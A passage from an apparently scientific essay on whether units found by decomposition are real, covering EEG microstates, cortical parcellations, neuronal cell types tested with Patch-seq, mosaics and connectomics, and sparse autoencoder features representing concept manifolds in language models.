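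These results show that labels discard useful information, but they don't show that the states are continuous. Wu and colleagues predicted diagnosis and age, not unseen EEG. Graded scores could also help if the brain had discrete states that the electrodes recorded more clearly at some moments than at others. Changing g from 1 to 10 reduced the average advantage only from 1.44 times to 1.39 times, but this is also weak evidence about discreteness. The threshold was a percentile, so g had little influence on which moments exceeded it, and would have had none with only two maps.

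### Gradients in cells and cortex

Gene expression differs sharply between neurons and the brain's supporting cells, but it often varies continuously within a narrowly defined type of neuron. In the main excitatory neurons of CA1, a part of the hippocampus, the expression of many genes changes gradually from one end of CA1 to the other. Such gradients are widespread in the nervous system and can matter for function, as they seem to in the parvalbumin neurons of the striatum.

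An analyst can look for cells that lie between types by repeatedly assigning every cell to a type, using a different part of the data each time. Tasic and colleagues did this in their 2018 study of the mouse cortex and called about 11% of the cells intermediate because their assignments varied. A low percentage can occur even when there are no gaps between types. If k-means divides the evenly filled line into four and the borders move by up to 0.01 between repetitions, only 6% of the points ever change groups. The percentage depends on how far the borders move as well as on how many cells lie near them, so the analyst still has to measure the density between types.

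The alternative to dividing the cortex into parcels is to describe it with gradients. A gradient gives each point on the cortex a number, so that points with similar connections have similar numbers. In 2016, Daniel Margulies and colleagues found that the main gradient runs from areas for sensation and movement to the default mode network, a group of regions more active when people are not attending to the outside world. If connections change gradually everywhere, a parcel border is like a contour line on a smooth hillside. It marks a real value on the gradient, but connections don't change abruptly there.

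Averaging can make sharp borders look gradual. Suppose everyone has a sharp border between two areas, but its position varies between people with a standard deviation of 5 mm. In the group average, the transition from 10% to 90% of the difference between the areas spans about 13 mm. Blurring the scans to reduce noise widens this transition further. A gradient in a group map is therefore weak evidence that individual brains lack sharp borders, and the test should use scans of individual people, blurred as little as possible.

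Ru Kong and colleagues compared parcels with gradients in 2023 by using each to predict people's behavioural scores from their brain scans. The main gradients predicted as well as parcels only when the researchers included at least 40 to 60 of them, whereas most studies use one. This is evidence against replacing parcels with a single gradient. But many gradients added together can describe sharp borders, and parcels can approximate gradual change, so the result doesn't show that the cortex is divided into parcels.

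### Concepts on curves

A language model may also arrange related concepts along a curve or curved surface, which researchers call a manifold. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in text of a fixed width. To do this, the model has to track how many characters are already on the line.

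Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that respond to this count, each over a limited range. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. The model's average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a single twisting curve, although the features look like ten units when taken separately. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation in these averages. Two or three neighbouring features are active at a time, and their relative strengths give the positions in between. When the researchers removed those six dimensions from the model's activations, its predictions of line breaks became much worse, while its other predictions changed little.

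A straight line through the activations explains 98.5% of the variance in the character count. An analyst who relied on that fit alone would have missed the curve, just as one who relies on explained variance would miss the circle. We cannot conclude from a good fit that a representation is straight or that a set of points has gaps.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* describes three ways in which an SAE can represent such a curve:

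- **Capture:** a small fixed group of features spans the whole curve and represents every point on it.
- **Shattering:** each feature covers its own stretch of the curve, with little overlap.
- **Dilution:** many features overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

The researchers trained five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts such as temperatures, colours and years. The SAEs reconstructed the activations well but mostly diluted the curves. For years, some features responded to the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. An analyst examining only one of these features would see only part of how the model represents a year.

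The researchers grouped features by when they were active. Features that together capture a curve tend to be active at the same time, while features that cover different stretches of it tend not to be. Both patterns differ from what independent features would produce. The directions of the features were much less useful for grouping them, because two features on the same curve can point in unrelated directions. From activity alone, the researchers recovered groups for temperature and colour, and found an unexpected group for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

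### Why an SAE divides a curve

The sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to divide a curve finely. Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1, the SAE's features are evenly spaced around it, and the two nearest features reconstruct each point exactly. The average L1 penalty, as a multiple of its coefficient, is 1.27 with four features, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24. Four features are enough for perfect reconstruction, so adding more only reduces the penalty.

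Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked whether a large SAE might therefore spend most of its features on a few common curves and miss rarer concepts. In their model, the frequency of a concept is proportional to its rank raised to the power −(1 + α), and the loss on a manifold with n features is proportional to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the dictionary. If β is smaller, it grows as

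N^((1+β)/(1+α))

where N is the number of features. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many features would find only about five times as many concepts. In a simulation where only the most common concept was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million features found just 3 million concepts.

Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way. On hollow spheres, where every point has the same strength, their SAEs kept improving slowly as they gained features. When the strength also varied, as it probably does in real models, the SAEs stopped improving after about two features per dimension. Dividing a curve finely should also produce features with almost identical directions, but they found few of these in the Gemma Scope SAEs.

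The value of α is uncertain too. Michaud and colleagues suggest 0.5 to 0.7, based on how often Gemma Scope features are active. But the frequencies they measured fall as rank to the power −0.57 or −0.74. By their definition, those exponents equal −(1 + α), which would make α negative and rule out the harmful case. Their other estimate, from how language models improve with size, is between 0.07 and 0.34. That range would allow the harmful case, since they measured a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions.

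When data fill a circle evenly, rotating all the features together changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. This can explain why features in a shared plane differ between runs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* treats each set of features as equally valid. The circle is then a better candidate for a real unit than any one feature, because it stays the same when the features change.

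Uneven data can remove this freedom. If a model puts the seven days of the week at seven separate points on a circle, and one feature points at each day, then each day needs only one active feature. If the features are rotated halfway to the next day, each day needs two, and the L1 penalty rises by 11%. Gurnee and colleagues found similar character-count features in dictionaries of different sizes, although some features split. The character count has a starting point, and the features cover wider ranges as it grows, which may explain why the divisions are more consistent than they would be on a uniform circle.

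A curve in the activations may also play a smaller role in the model's computation than its shape suggests. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finds the larger of two numbers. Its representations of numbers are curved, but the comparison mainly uses each number's position along a single direction. The model adds the two numbers' directions to form a plane, and moving the activations within that plane changes its answer predictably. For this task, a feature that followed the straight direction would be a better description than one that covered part of the curve. Another task, such as addition, might use the curve.

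### Real gaps that the tests can miss

Units can be separate, rather than slices of a continuum, even when a test finds no gap between them. Suppose two cell types are equally common, and their true expression levels for a gene are 0 and 1.5. If measurement adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1, a histogram of the measured levels has only one peak. A second peak appears only when the two averages are more than two standard deviations apart. Collecting more cells makes the histogram smoother but does not create a dip.

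Halving the noise creates a dip between the distributions of the two cell types, and so does combining genes. If the types differ by 1.5 standard deviations in each of four genes with independent noise, their summed expression differs by 3 standard deviations. Other kinds of evidence can also help, such as the regular spacing between retinal cells of the same type.

EEG adds a further difficulty because each electrode records a mixture of sources. Two groups of neurons could switch on and off abruptly, but if their strengths varied independently, their combined scalp maps would fill the whole range between the map of one group and the map of the other. The results of Mishra and colleagues are therefore evidence against discrete microstates on the scalp, where researchers define and measure them, but not against abrupt changes in the sources.

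A system can also be discrete at one level and graded below it. The primary visual cortex has a distinctive band of nerve fibres that ends abruptly at its border with the next area. Inside that border, the cortex contains a continuous map of the visual field, with neighbouring points responding to neighbouring places. Dividing the area into ten parcels would create artificial borders within it, but the outer border would still be real. Similarly, CA1 neurons can form a distinct type even though their gene expression changes gradually from one end of CA1 to the other.

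Comparing a purely discrete model with a continuous one can give the wrong answer. If the cells form two separate types, each with a gradient inside it, the discrete model misses the gradients and the continuous model predicts intermediate cells that do not exist. An analyst should include a third model that allows variation within separate types, and test all three on the same held-out cells.

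## Changing the algorithm, the task or the data

Another way to test a unit is to look for it with a different algorithm. If both algorithms find it, it can't be explained by the peculiarities of one of them, but their agreement is no evidence for an assumption they share. For example, suppose an analyst has used k-means to cut the evenly filled line into quarters. K-medoids, which uses actual data points as centres, returns the same quarters, and so does a rule that puts equal numbers of neighbouring points in each group, because the analyst told all three to make four groups. A density-based algorithm, which joins any points that lie close together and isn't told how many groups to make, returns a single group.

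### Five algorithms for microstates

In *EEG Microstate Sequences From Different Clustering Algorithms Are Information-Theoretically Invariant*, von Wegner, Knaut and Laufs (2018) ran five algorithms on two minutes of resting EEG from each of 20 healthy people. The algorithms were modified k-means, a hierarchical algorithm called AAHC, k-medoids, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). Microstate researchers mostly use the first two. AAHC starts with every map in its own cluster, then repeatedly breaks up the worst cluster and moves its members to the others.

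The table gives the average results. Label entropy is highest, at ln 4 (about 1.386), when all four labels are equally common. The entropy rate measures how uncertain the next label is once the preceding ones are known. The period is the delay after which the sequence tends to repeat.

| Algorithm | Explained variance | Label entropy | Entropy rate | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified k-means | 66% | 1.38 | 1.10 | 50.0 ms |
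| AAHC | 61% | 1.36 | 1.09 | 49.6 ms |
| k-medoids | 58% | 1.32 | 1.07 | 49.8 ms |
| PCA | 61% | 1.16 | 0.92 | 49.8 ms |
| ICA | 48% | 1.23 | 0.96 | 50.9 ms |

Of these four measures, only the period can fairly be called "invariant". The other three differed significantly between algorithms, although the entropy rates of k-means, AAHC and k-medoids were too close to tell apart with 20 people.

Von Wegner and colleagues conclude that the properties they tested are inherent features of resting EEG. That is plausible for the period at which the labels repeat, but a feature that appears with any set of maps can't be evidence for a particular set. In the earlier example of two groups of neurons oscillating a quarter of a cycle apart, a 10 Hz rhythm would make the labels repeat every 50 milliseconds whichever maps were used.

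In all five analyses, the algorithm received only the maps at peaks of global field power (GFP) and had to return four maps. The researchers then labelled every moment with the single map that fitted best. PCA and ICA allow several patterns to be active at once, but this labelling allows only one. The comparison therefore could not test whether the brain is in one state at a time, or whether there are four states.

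The algorithms agreed less on the maps than on the timing. For each pair of algorithms, the researchers took the highest correlation between any map from one and any map from the other. This averaged 0.83 for AAHC and k-means. But the two most similar maps within the AAHC set, which are supposed to represent different states, had an average correlation of 0.82.

### Hidden Markov models

The researchers who found ordinary-looking microstates in phase-randomised surrogates also compared algorithms on a larger set of recordings. Modified k-means and two versions of AAHC gave nearly the same results, while the results from a hidden Markov model differed most.

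A hidden Markov model assumes that the brain is always in one of K states that nobody observes directly. Each state produces signals with its own statistical pattern, and a fixed table gives the probability of moving from one state to another at the next moment. A program looks for the patterns and probabilities that best account for the recording, then works out the most probable sequence of states. Microstate analysis also assumes that there are separate states and that only one is active at a time, so even perfect agreement between the two methods would not test that assumption.

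In practice the two methods agree poorly. Coquelet, De Tiège and colleagues (2022), in *Microstates and power envelope hidden Markov modeling probe bursting brain activity*, recorded 42 resting adults with EEG and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic field. They applied both methods to the same recordings, but gave the hidden Markov model the signal's changing strength rather than the voltages. In the EEG, the correlation between the presence of a microstate and the presence of a hidden state stayed below 0.09. If each is present a quarter of the time, a correlation of 0.09 means that the hidden state is present during 32% of the microstate's time, compared with 25% by chance.

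Hidden states in the EEG also lasted longer than microstates, at 165 milliseconds on average. Microstates averaged 126 milliseconds when the researchers labelled only the GFP peaks and filled in the time between them. When they labelled every moment separately, the average fell to 37 milliseconds at 40 samples a second and 14 milliseconds at 200. The familiar microstate duration of about 100 milliseconds therefore depended on filling in the time between peaks.

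Coquelet and colleagues still think microstates reflect neural events, partly because pure noise sampled 200 times a second could change faster than every 14 milliseconds. But Hlinka and Hadrava's white-noise experiment showed that filtering also stops noise from changing that fast, so filtered noise would be a fairer comparison.

Microstates depended more on the instrument than hidden states did. Microstates from simultaneous EEG and MEG recordings hardly coincided, with correlations below 0.002, while the hidden states involved similar brain networks in both. EEG and MEG are sensitive to different sources, and their GFP peaks occur at different moments, so the EEG microstates could still be real events. But if each microstate were a state of the whole brain, both instruments should detect the switches at about the same time, even if the maps looked different.

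Disagreement between methods doesn't show which one is wrong, or that either is. Tait and Zhang (2022), in *MEG cortical microstates*, simulated recordings with known states. When the states differed in which regions were active, microstate analysis recovered them best and hidden Markov models did very poorly. When the states had the same pattern of activity but differed in rhythm and in synchrony between regions, hidden Markov models did well, while microstate analysis, PCA and ICA all failed. The hidden Markov models also had far more data in the second case (20 five-minute trials) than in the first (single one-minute trials). A real brain could have both kinds of state, and each method would then miss one of them.

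### Two measures of order

Even when the labels are the same, the choice of measure can reverse a finding. *A Quantitative Comparison of Two Methods for Higher-Order EEG Microstate Syntax Analysis* (von Wegner, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) compares two measures that researchers often interpret as the randomness of a microstate sequence. The entropy rate, as calculated here, measures how uncertain the next label is given the few before it. Sample entropy measures how often matching short runs of labels, anywhere in the recording, are followed by the same label.

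If the next label depends only on the current one, the two measures are

entropy rate = −Σ Pᵢⱼ log₂ Tᵢⱼ

sample entropy ≈ −log₂ Σ Pᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ

Here Tᵢⱼ is the probability that label j follows label i, and Pᵢⱼ is the share of all steps that go from i to j. With two labels that each have a 90% chance of repeating at the next step, the entropy rate is 0.47 bits and the sample entropy is 0.29. An analyst therefore has to check whether each value is higher or lower than this simple model predicts, instead of comparing the raw values.

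Von Wegner and colleagues did this for 200-second recordings from 24 healthy people. The entropy rate was lower than the model predicted, which indicates more order than in the model, but sample entropy was higher, which indicates less. Their explanation is that the entropy rate depends on the last few moments, while sample entropy compares distant parts of the recording and rises if the person becomes drowsy or a state returns with a slightly different duration. When they removed repeated labels, so that AABBB became AB, both measures indicated more order than in the model.

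Removing repeats also reversed the comparison with 25 people with Alzheimer's disease. Both measures were lower in patients when repeats were included and higher when they were removed. Luke Tait and colleagues had earlier reported the opposite for sequences without repeats, but they used 20 seconds of EEG with eyes open, whereas von Wegner and colleagues used 200 seconds with eyes closed. A claim that a disease makes microstate sequences more random is hard to assess without knowing the measure, the length of the recording and whether the analyst removed repeats.

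### Parcels that move with the task

An analyst can also keep the algorithm and change the task. Tait and Zhang repeated their microstate analysis on recordings of people listening passively to sounds. They found nine states, compared with ten at rest, because two had merged. The others closely matched the resting states. A state that includes the auditory cortex became more common between 70 and 280 milliseconds after a sound. Listening therefore changed how often the states occurred more than the states themselves, though a more demanding task might have a larger effect.

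Brain parcels seem to change more. *There is no single functional atlas even for a single individual* (2020) analyzed many fMRI scans of one person and repeated the analysis on two other datasets. Parcels based on connectivity changed substantially with what the person was doing. Constable, one of the study's researchers, reports in *Structure–function relationships across scales* (2026) that the changes were consistent enough to predict the task from the parcels. Random error in the borders could not have allowed this prediction.

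Constable concludes that the brain has a fixed anatomy but a flexible functional organisation. An atlas parcel contains tens of millions of neurons, and different subsets of them work together in different tasks. On this view, the brain has no single set of functional parcels.

The other interpretation is that the areas are fixed but the coupling between them changes. Suppose three areas, A, B and C, lie in a row, and an analyst asks for two parcels. In one task, B's activity has a correlation of 0.7 with A's and 0.3 with C's, so the method returns AB and C. In another task, the correlations are reversed, so it returns A and BC. The areas have not moved, but the border between the parcels has shifted from one side of B to the other, and the analyst could identify the task from the parcels' sizes.

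Constable addresses the related objection that a small change in one region could make the algorithm rearrange the whole map. He replies that connections also change inside the parcels of a fixed atlas, where no border can move, and that these changes predict the task too. This is good evidence that the changes are not just instability in the algorithm, but it does not rule out smaller fixed areas. If an atlas parcel contained two such areas, A and B, a change in the coupling between them would appear as a change inside the parcel.

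If the areas are fixed, borders should appear in only a limited number of places however many tasks are tested, and combining enough tasks should reveal all of them. If there are no fixed areas, new tasks should keep producing borders in new places.

Some evidence supports fixed borders in the cerebellum. *A hierarchical atlas of the human cerebellum for functional precision mapping* compared parcellations from several sets of scans. Parcellations based on a wide range of tasks captured borders that were fairly stable across tasks, while resting scans and scans of people moving one limb at a time gave quite different borders. A narrow task may not reveal a border if the areas on either side behave alike during that task, so a difference between two tasks does not show that either set of borders is wrong.

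Measuring how much a task moves the borders also requires knowing how much the borders differ between two scans under the same conditions. *Individual connectivity-based parcellations reflect functional properties of human auditory cortex* includes this comparison. People's parcels during a speech task overlapped more with their own resting parcels than with other people's parcels during the task. In nearly every comparison, two resting sessions from the same person agreed even better. The task therefore affects these parcels, but it changes them less than they vary between people.

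Whether a parcel is real or made by the method may depend on where it is in the cortex. *Unraveling reproducible dynamic states of individual brain functional parcellation* divided each person's scans into three-minute windows and clustered the windows by the shape of the parcel around a chosen point. Parcels took a greater number of distinct shapes in parts of the cingulate cortex, which combines many kinds of information, than in the visual cortex. For many of these shapes, the average maps from two separate 2.5-hour sets of scans had a correlation above 0.9. But because the shapes were found by clustering, a parcel that changed shape gradually could also produce them.

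Researchers who use one atlas for every task should at least check whether connections inside its parcels change. Otherwise they could mistake a rearrangement within a parcel for a change in its connections to other parcels.

### Cell types and temporary states

Experience changes which genes a neuron expresses, and sequencing records each cell at only one moment, so a cluster may be a temporary state rather than a cell type. The Transmitter's *Where do cell states end and cell types begin?* describes unpublished research which found that clustering algorithms designed to identify cell types can also pick out neurons in a seizure state.

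One remedy is an algorithm that does not assign each cell to a single group. Dylan Kotliar and colleagues used matrix factorisation, which in simplified form describes the expression of cell i as

xᵢ ≈ Σₖ uᵢₖ gₖ

Each gₖ is a program, a set of genes with their levels of expression, and uᵢₖ is how strongly cell i uses it. A cell can use an identity program and an activity program at the same time. If a tissue had five cell types and three temporary activity programs that any cell could switch on or off independently, clustering fine enough to separate every combination would return 5 × 2³ = 40 groups. Matrix factorisation could describe the same cells with 5 + 3 = 8 programs.

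Kotliar and colleagues tested their method on cells from the visual cortex of mice that had been kept in the dark or exposed to light. They found activity programs within individual cell types and across several types. Changing the animals' experience provides evidence unavailable from a new algorithm alone, because the eight programs and the 40 clusters could fit one sample equally well.

The same experiment can test a single cluster. If the cluster contained 5% of neurons in mice kept in the dark and 15% in mice that had just spent an hour in the light, existing neurons must have switched into it, since the adult cortex doesn't grow neurons that fast. If the share didn't change, the cluster could be either a cell type or a state that light doesn't affect.

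How long a change lasts is also not enough to separate types from states. Some changes in gene expression persist long after the experience that caused them, and experience can also alter the chemical marks on DNA that help maintain a mature neuron's identity. A better criterion is whether a cell returns to its usual pattern after a disturbance, as Mukamel and Ngai's definition requires, but this is harder to apply to expression that varies with a cell's position in the brain. The Transmitter leaves open whether such gradients represent subtypes or one type responding to different surroundings.

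### The geometry built into each autoencoder

For SAEs, changing the algorithm usually means changing the rule that turns the encoder's raw values into feature activations. Hindupur and colleagues argue that this rule determines which concepts a single feature can isolate. They write the encoder as a projection. It first calculates raw values v = Wᵀx + b from the activation x, then finds the closest point to v in a set S of permitted answers:

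z = the π in S that minimises ‖π − v‖²

For ReLU, S contains every list of numbers with no negative entries, and for TopK, only those with at most k entries above zero. JumpReLU adds a jump at each feature's threshold. Training minimises the usual reconstruction error and sparsity penalty, but only over activations the encoder can produce. Each design therefore solves a different restricted version of sparse coding.

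A ReLU feature is active wherever wᵢ·x + bᵢ is above zero, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU can shift the boundary but not bend it. Suppose three concepts lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. A feature that is active above 1.5 covers the second and third concepts, and one that is active below 2.5 covers the first and second. No ReLU feature can be active on the second alone. The SAE still represents the second concept, because it is the only one that activates both features, but someone inspecting the features one at a time would not find it.

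A TopK feature is active when its raw value is among the k largest. Doubling the length of an activation does not change this ranking, apart from the effect of the constants b, so TopK works best for concepts that differ in direction. TopK also allows the same number of active features for every input, although some concepts need more dimensions than others.

Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE without these restrictions, called SpaDE. Each feature has a prototype wᵢ, a location in activation space, and the encoder calculates

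z = sparsemax(−λ‖x − wᵢ‖²)

Sparsemax replaces the values with the closest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. If λ is 1 and the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.1, 0.4 and 2, the activations are 0.65, 0.35 and 0. A feature is therefore active only near its prototype, and the number of active features can vary.

### Concepts that do not fit

The researchers first tested the designs on clusters of points in a plane, with each cluster standing for a concept. They scored features with F1, which is 1 if a feature is active on every example of a concept and on nothing else. A feature that is active on every example, but also on twice as many other points, scores 0.5. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 for one that no straight line could separate. TopK did rather poorly on both clusters,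 and SpaDE scored 1 on both.

A second test used five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded that cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs used more features for clusters with more dimensions, and nearly always reached 80%.

Hindupur and colleagues then trained a small language model on sentences from an artificial grammar and looked for features that matched parts of speech. SpaDE had features that matched perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. On DINOv2, an image model, SpaDE's best features matched each of the ten image classes more closely than the other designs' best features did. A few matches were perfect, including those for French horns and petrol pumps.

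These tests support the claim that a design can miss concepts that do not fit its assumptions, but they favour SpaDE because each example belonged to only one concept, whereas a sentence can be about a bridge, a city and a holiday. SpaDE is also biased, since it assumes that distance separates concepts. In the two-dimensional test, its activations split one cluster into two groups, although the researchers had generated it as a single concept. Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that SpaDE is the best design in general.

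The ranking of designs also changes with the data. TopK did far better than JumpReLU on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, where the planted concepts were directions. But TopK did poorly on Hindupur and colleagues' data, which had clusters of different dimensions. Nobody knows how closely a large language model resembles either case, and different concepts in the same model may have different geometries.

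Peng and colleagues trained one design on different texts, which does not test the design's geometric assumption. A better check is to train a ReLU SAE and a SpaDE on the same activations and look for features that are active on the same inputs. If both contain a feature for deception, neither the ReLU SAE's flat boundaries nor SpaDE's distances to prototypes can fully explain it. If only one does, an auditor should test that feature further before dismissing it, because the other design may be unable to isolate the concept.

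## Checking units against measurements not used to find them

All algorithms run on the same measurements are subject to the same flaws in those measurements, so a stronger test is to compare the units with a kind of measurement that the decomposition did not use. If clustering has grouped cells by an artifact of RNA sequencing, there is no reason to expect the groups to differ in how their cells fire.

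Passing this check is stronger evidence for the variation behind the units than for their borders. If temperature rises steadily along the evenly filled line from the earlier example, the four quarters explain 94% of the variance in temperature, although k-means did not use temperature to find them. Temperature follows position on the line, which is real, so any way of cutting the line will predict temperature fairly well. To test the borders, the analyst has to check whether temperature differs more between points on either side of a border than between points equally far apart inside a quarter.

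### Genes, shape and firing in the same neurons

Cell types are best suited to this test, because researchers can measure the same neuron in several ways. In a technique called Patch-seq, a researcher attaches a fine glass pipette to a living neuron in a slice of brain, injects pulses of current and records how the neuron fires. Dye from the pipette spreads into the neuron's branches, so the researcher can trace their shape later. Finally, the researcher sucks out some of the cell's contents and sequences the RNA.

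In *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex*, Scala, Kobak and colleagues (2020) compared cell types defined by gene expression with the shape and firing of neurons from adult mice. They took 90 types from a parallel study that had clustered other cells by gene expression, without using shape or firing. They then assigned each of more than 1,300 neurons to the type whose average expression it matched best. This left 1,227 neurons in 77 types, and about half of those neurons had a traced shape.

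The broad families passed the test. A family contains several types and usually takes its name from a gene its members express, such as *Pvalb*, *Sst* or *Vip*. Scala and colleagues guessed each neuron's family from the ten neurons with the most similar electrical behaviour, and were mostly right. They mainly confused two excitatory families that send their fibres to different places but fire in similar ways. Shape and electrical behaviour together separated the families better than either did alone.

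Types within a family mostly merged into one another. In the *Vip* family, for example, the time a neuron's voltage takes to respond to a current fell gradually from one type to the next. A few types were distinct, including the chandelier cells, which differed in gene expression, shape and firing. Scala and colleagues suggest that cortical neurons fall into a few large groups rather than many small ones.

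For 200 pairs of types from the same family, they also compared the distance between the two types in gene expression with the distance in electrical behaviour. The correlation was 0.60. This is good evidence that the layout of the types in gene expression is real, but it doesn't favour a continuum, because separate types that diverged along the branches of a tree would also give a positive correlation.

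Variation within single types is more informative. One type, *Sst Pvalb Calb2*, contains both fast-firing and slower cells, and the fast ones mostly lie in one part of the type's range of gene expression. In a *Vip* type, the cells near the border with a neighbouring type behaved like cells of that neighbouring type. Some of these cells could be mislabelled, since errors in measuring RNA would put some cells on the wrong side of even a sharp border. But Scala and colleagues' example cells from both types were labelled with at least 95% confidence, so mislabelling is unlikely to explain all of the pattern.

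Boyd's account of kinds requires something that makes the properties go together, and the study also hints at what that might be. A model using 25 genes predicted 38% of the variation in 17 electrical properties. A model restricted to genes for ion channels, the pores that produce a neuron's electrical signals, still predicted 33%. Ion channels are a plausible causal link between genes and firing, though the analysis found only correlations.

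In *Transcriptomic neuron types vary topographically in function and morphology*, Shainer, Kappel and colleagues (2025) matched gene expression with visual responses in the zebrafish optic tectum, a part of the brain that turns what the fish sees into movement. Neurons with similar gene expression could differ in shape, connections and responses, depending on where in the tectum they were. If a cell type defined by gene expression doesn't predict firing, that is therefore only weak evidence against the type, because the cells' surroundings may account for the difference.

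### Cells that keep their distance

Biologists who study the retina can test cell types using only the cells' positions. Retinal cells of the same type space themselves out in a mosaic, presumably so that each type covers the whole visual field. Cells of different types are positioned independently of one another. *Eyewire II* (2026), a reconstruction of the mouse retina, sorted one class of cells by the shape of their axon terminals and recovered all 15 known types. Very few cells were too close to another of their own type for a mosaic.

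Wang, Koch and Sümbül (2024), in *Spatial transcriptomic data reveals pure cell types via the mosaic hypothesis*, took the test to the mouse cortex, and published a later version in *Cell Reports* in 2025. They used brain sections in which other researchers had measured gene expression and recorded the position of each cell. For each cluster, they calculated

K(r) = (average number of other cells of the cluster within distance r of a cell) / (cells of the cluster per unit area)

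L(r) = √( K(r) / π )

If the cells are placed at random, L(r) equals r. It is lower if they are spaced apart and higher if they are clustered. With 100 cells per square millimetre, a circle of radius 50 micrometres around a cell should contain 0.79 other cells on average by chance. If the real average is 0.5, L is 40 micrometres instead of 50.

Wang, Koch and Sümbül compared each cluster with simulated patterns and corrected for the number of tests. They tested only clusters with enough confidently labelled cells, because flattening a slice into an image can make distant cells look close and because the labels contain errors. In all the inhibitory clusters they tested, and most of the excitatory ones, cells tended to lie apart from others in the same cluster. This spacing disappeared when they merged clusters into larger groups.

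The merging is an important control because cell bodies can't overlap, so even randomly placed cells have a small gap around them. That gap would remain after merging, since cells of different types can't overlap either, but avoidance that acts only within a type should weaken. For example, an analyst might merge five equally common types positioned independently of one another. If each cell has half as many close neighbours of its own type as chance predicts, a cell in the merged group has 90% as many close neighbours as chance predicts.

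Wang, Koch and Sümbül propose avoidance as a possible gold standard for the purity of a cell type. The test can detect a cluster that lumps types together, but not a type that has been split too finely. If someone divides a true type in two at random, each half has half as many neighbours and half the density, so K and L stay the same and both halves pass. Testing whether cells of one cluster also avoid cells of the other would catch this mistake. A continuum could also pass, if cells avoid others in proportion to how similar their gene expression is.

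Other findings limit how widely the rule applies. *Three-dimensional single-cell transcriptome imaging of thick tissues* found that inhibitory neurons of the same family often sit side by side in the mouse cortex, perhaps because direct electrical contacts help them fire together. A family contains many types, so this fits the rule if the neighbours are usually of different types, which researchers could check in the same kind of images. In the superior colliculus, which receives signals directly from the retina, *Functional cell types in the mouse superior colliculus* grouped cells by their responses to visual stimuli and found that a cell's nearest neighbour was often of its own type.

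Even in the retina, a cell type can lose its even spacing. *Retinal neurons establish mosaic patterning by excluding homotypic somata from their dendritic territories* describes mice without the gene *Megf10*, in which one group of starburst cells lacks the usual gaps, though the researchers could still identify the cells by other markers. A cluster that fails the mosaic test may therefore be a real type that doesn't need even spacing or has no mechanism for producing it.

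### Wiring

A neuron's connections are another outside measurement, perhaps the one that matters most to what the neuron does. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) reconstructs more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses from one mouse. *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex* (Schneider-Mizell, Bodor and colleagues, 2024) maps over 70,000 synapses from inhibitory neurons in part of this tissue. Many of these neurons favoured certain groups of excitatory cells over others that were just as close, so proximity alone doesn't explain their wiring.

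However, electron microscopy doesn't reveal gene expression, so researchers assign a reconstructed neuron a transcriptomic type by finding Patch-seq neurons with a similar shape. *CAJAL enables analysis and integration of single-cell morphological data using metric geometry* did this for three Martinotti cells, inhibitory neurons that send an axon up towards the surface of the cortex. One was closer in shape to one *Sst* type, though the result was barely significant (p = 0.045), and the other two were closer to another *Sst* type. Clare Gamlin and colleagues applied the approach to more Martinotti cells and found that the predicted types differed in which cells they contacted.

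This is partly circular, because an axon that ends in the top layer of the cortex can only contact what is there. If shape determines both the predicted type and the available partners, the types will differ in wiring even if genes add nothing. A fairer test would be whether the type predicts a neuron's partners better than the position of its axon does.

Experiments that mark cells genetically can test connections without relying on cell shape. *Complementary networks of cortical somatostatin interneurons enforce layer specific control* mapped connections in the part of the mouse cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. Martinotti cells connected reciprocally with excitatory cells in layers 2/3 and 5, while a genetically distinct subtype of the same *Sst* family connected reciprocally with those in layer 4. So at least one division within the family matches a division in the wiring,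 even where firing changes gradually. This doesn't show that each of the 20 or so *Sst* types has its own wiring.

*Selective collateralization of transcriptomically distinct neurons organizes visual-stream output from the primary visual cortex* (2026) measured both gene expression and long-distance axon targets in the same neurons. Data of this kind could show directly whether borders between cell types coincide with changes in where neurons send their axons.

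### Borders in several kinds of brain image

Matthew Glasser and colleagues based their 2016 map of the human cortex on agreement between different measurements. They used scans of 210 young adults to measure the thickness of the cortex, activity during tasks and connectivity at rest, and to estimate the cortex's myelin (the fatty insulation around nerve fibres). For visual areas, they also used the way the cortex maps the visual field. Software marked where each measurement changed sharply. Anatomists on the team then drew borders where changes in at least two kinds of measurement coincided, using earlier anatomical studies as a guide.

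The map has 180 areas in each hemisphere, 97 of them new. Area 55b, for example, has less myelin than the areas above and below it and is active when people listen to stories. Myelin estimates and task activity come from different scans and depend on different physics, so noise in one is unlikely to produce a matching border in the other.

Two borders can still lie close together by chance. One hemisphere covers very roughly 900 square centimetres, so an average area is about the size of a square 22 millimetres on a side. A third of the points in such a square are within 2 millimetres of its edge. A randomly placed stretch of border would therefore often seem to agree with an existing one, particularly to an anatomist looking for agreement. Because Glasser and colleagues required agreement, the agreement they report is not independent evidence for the areas, just as matches between the two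 flies can no longer be used to test the cell types that depend on them.

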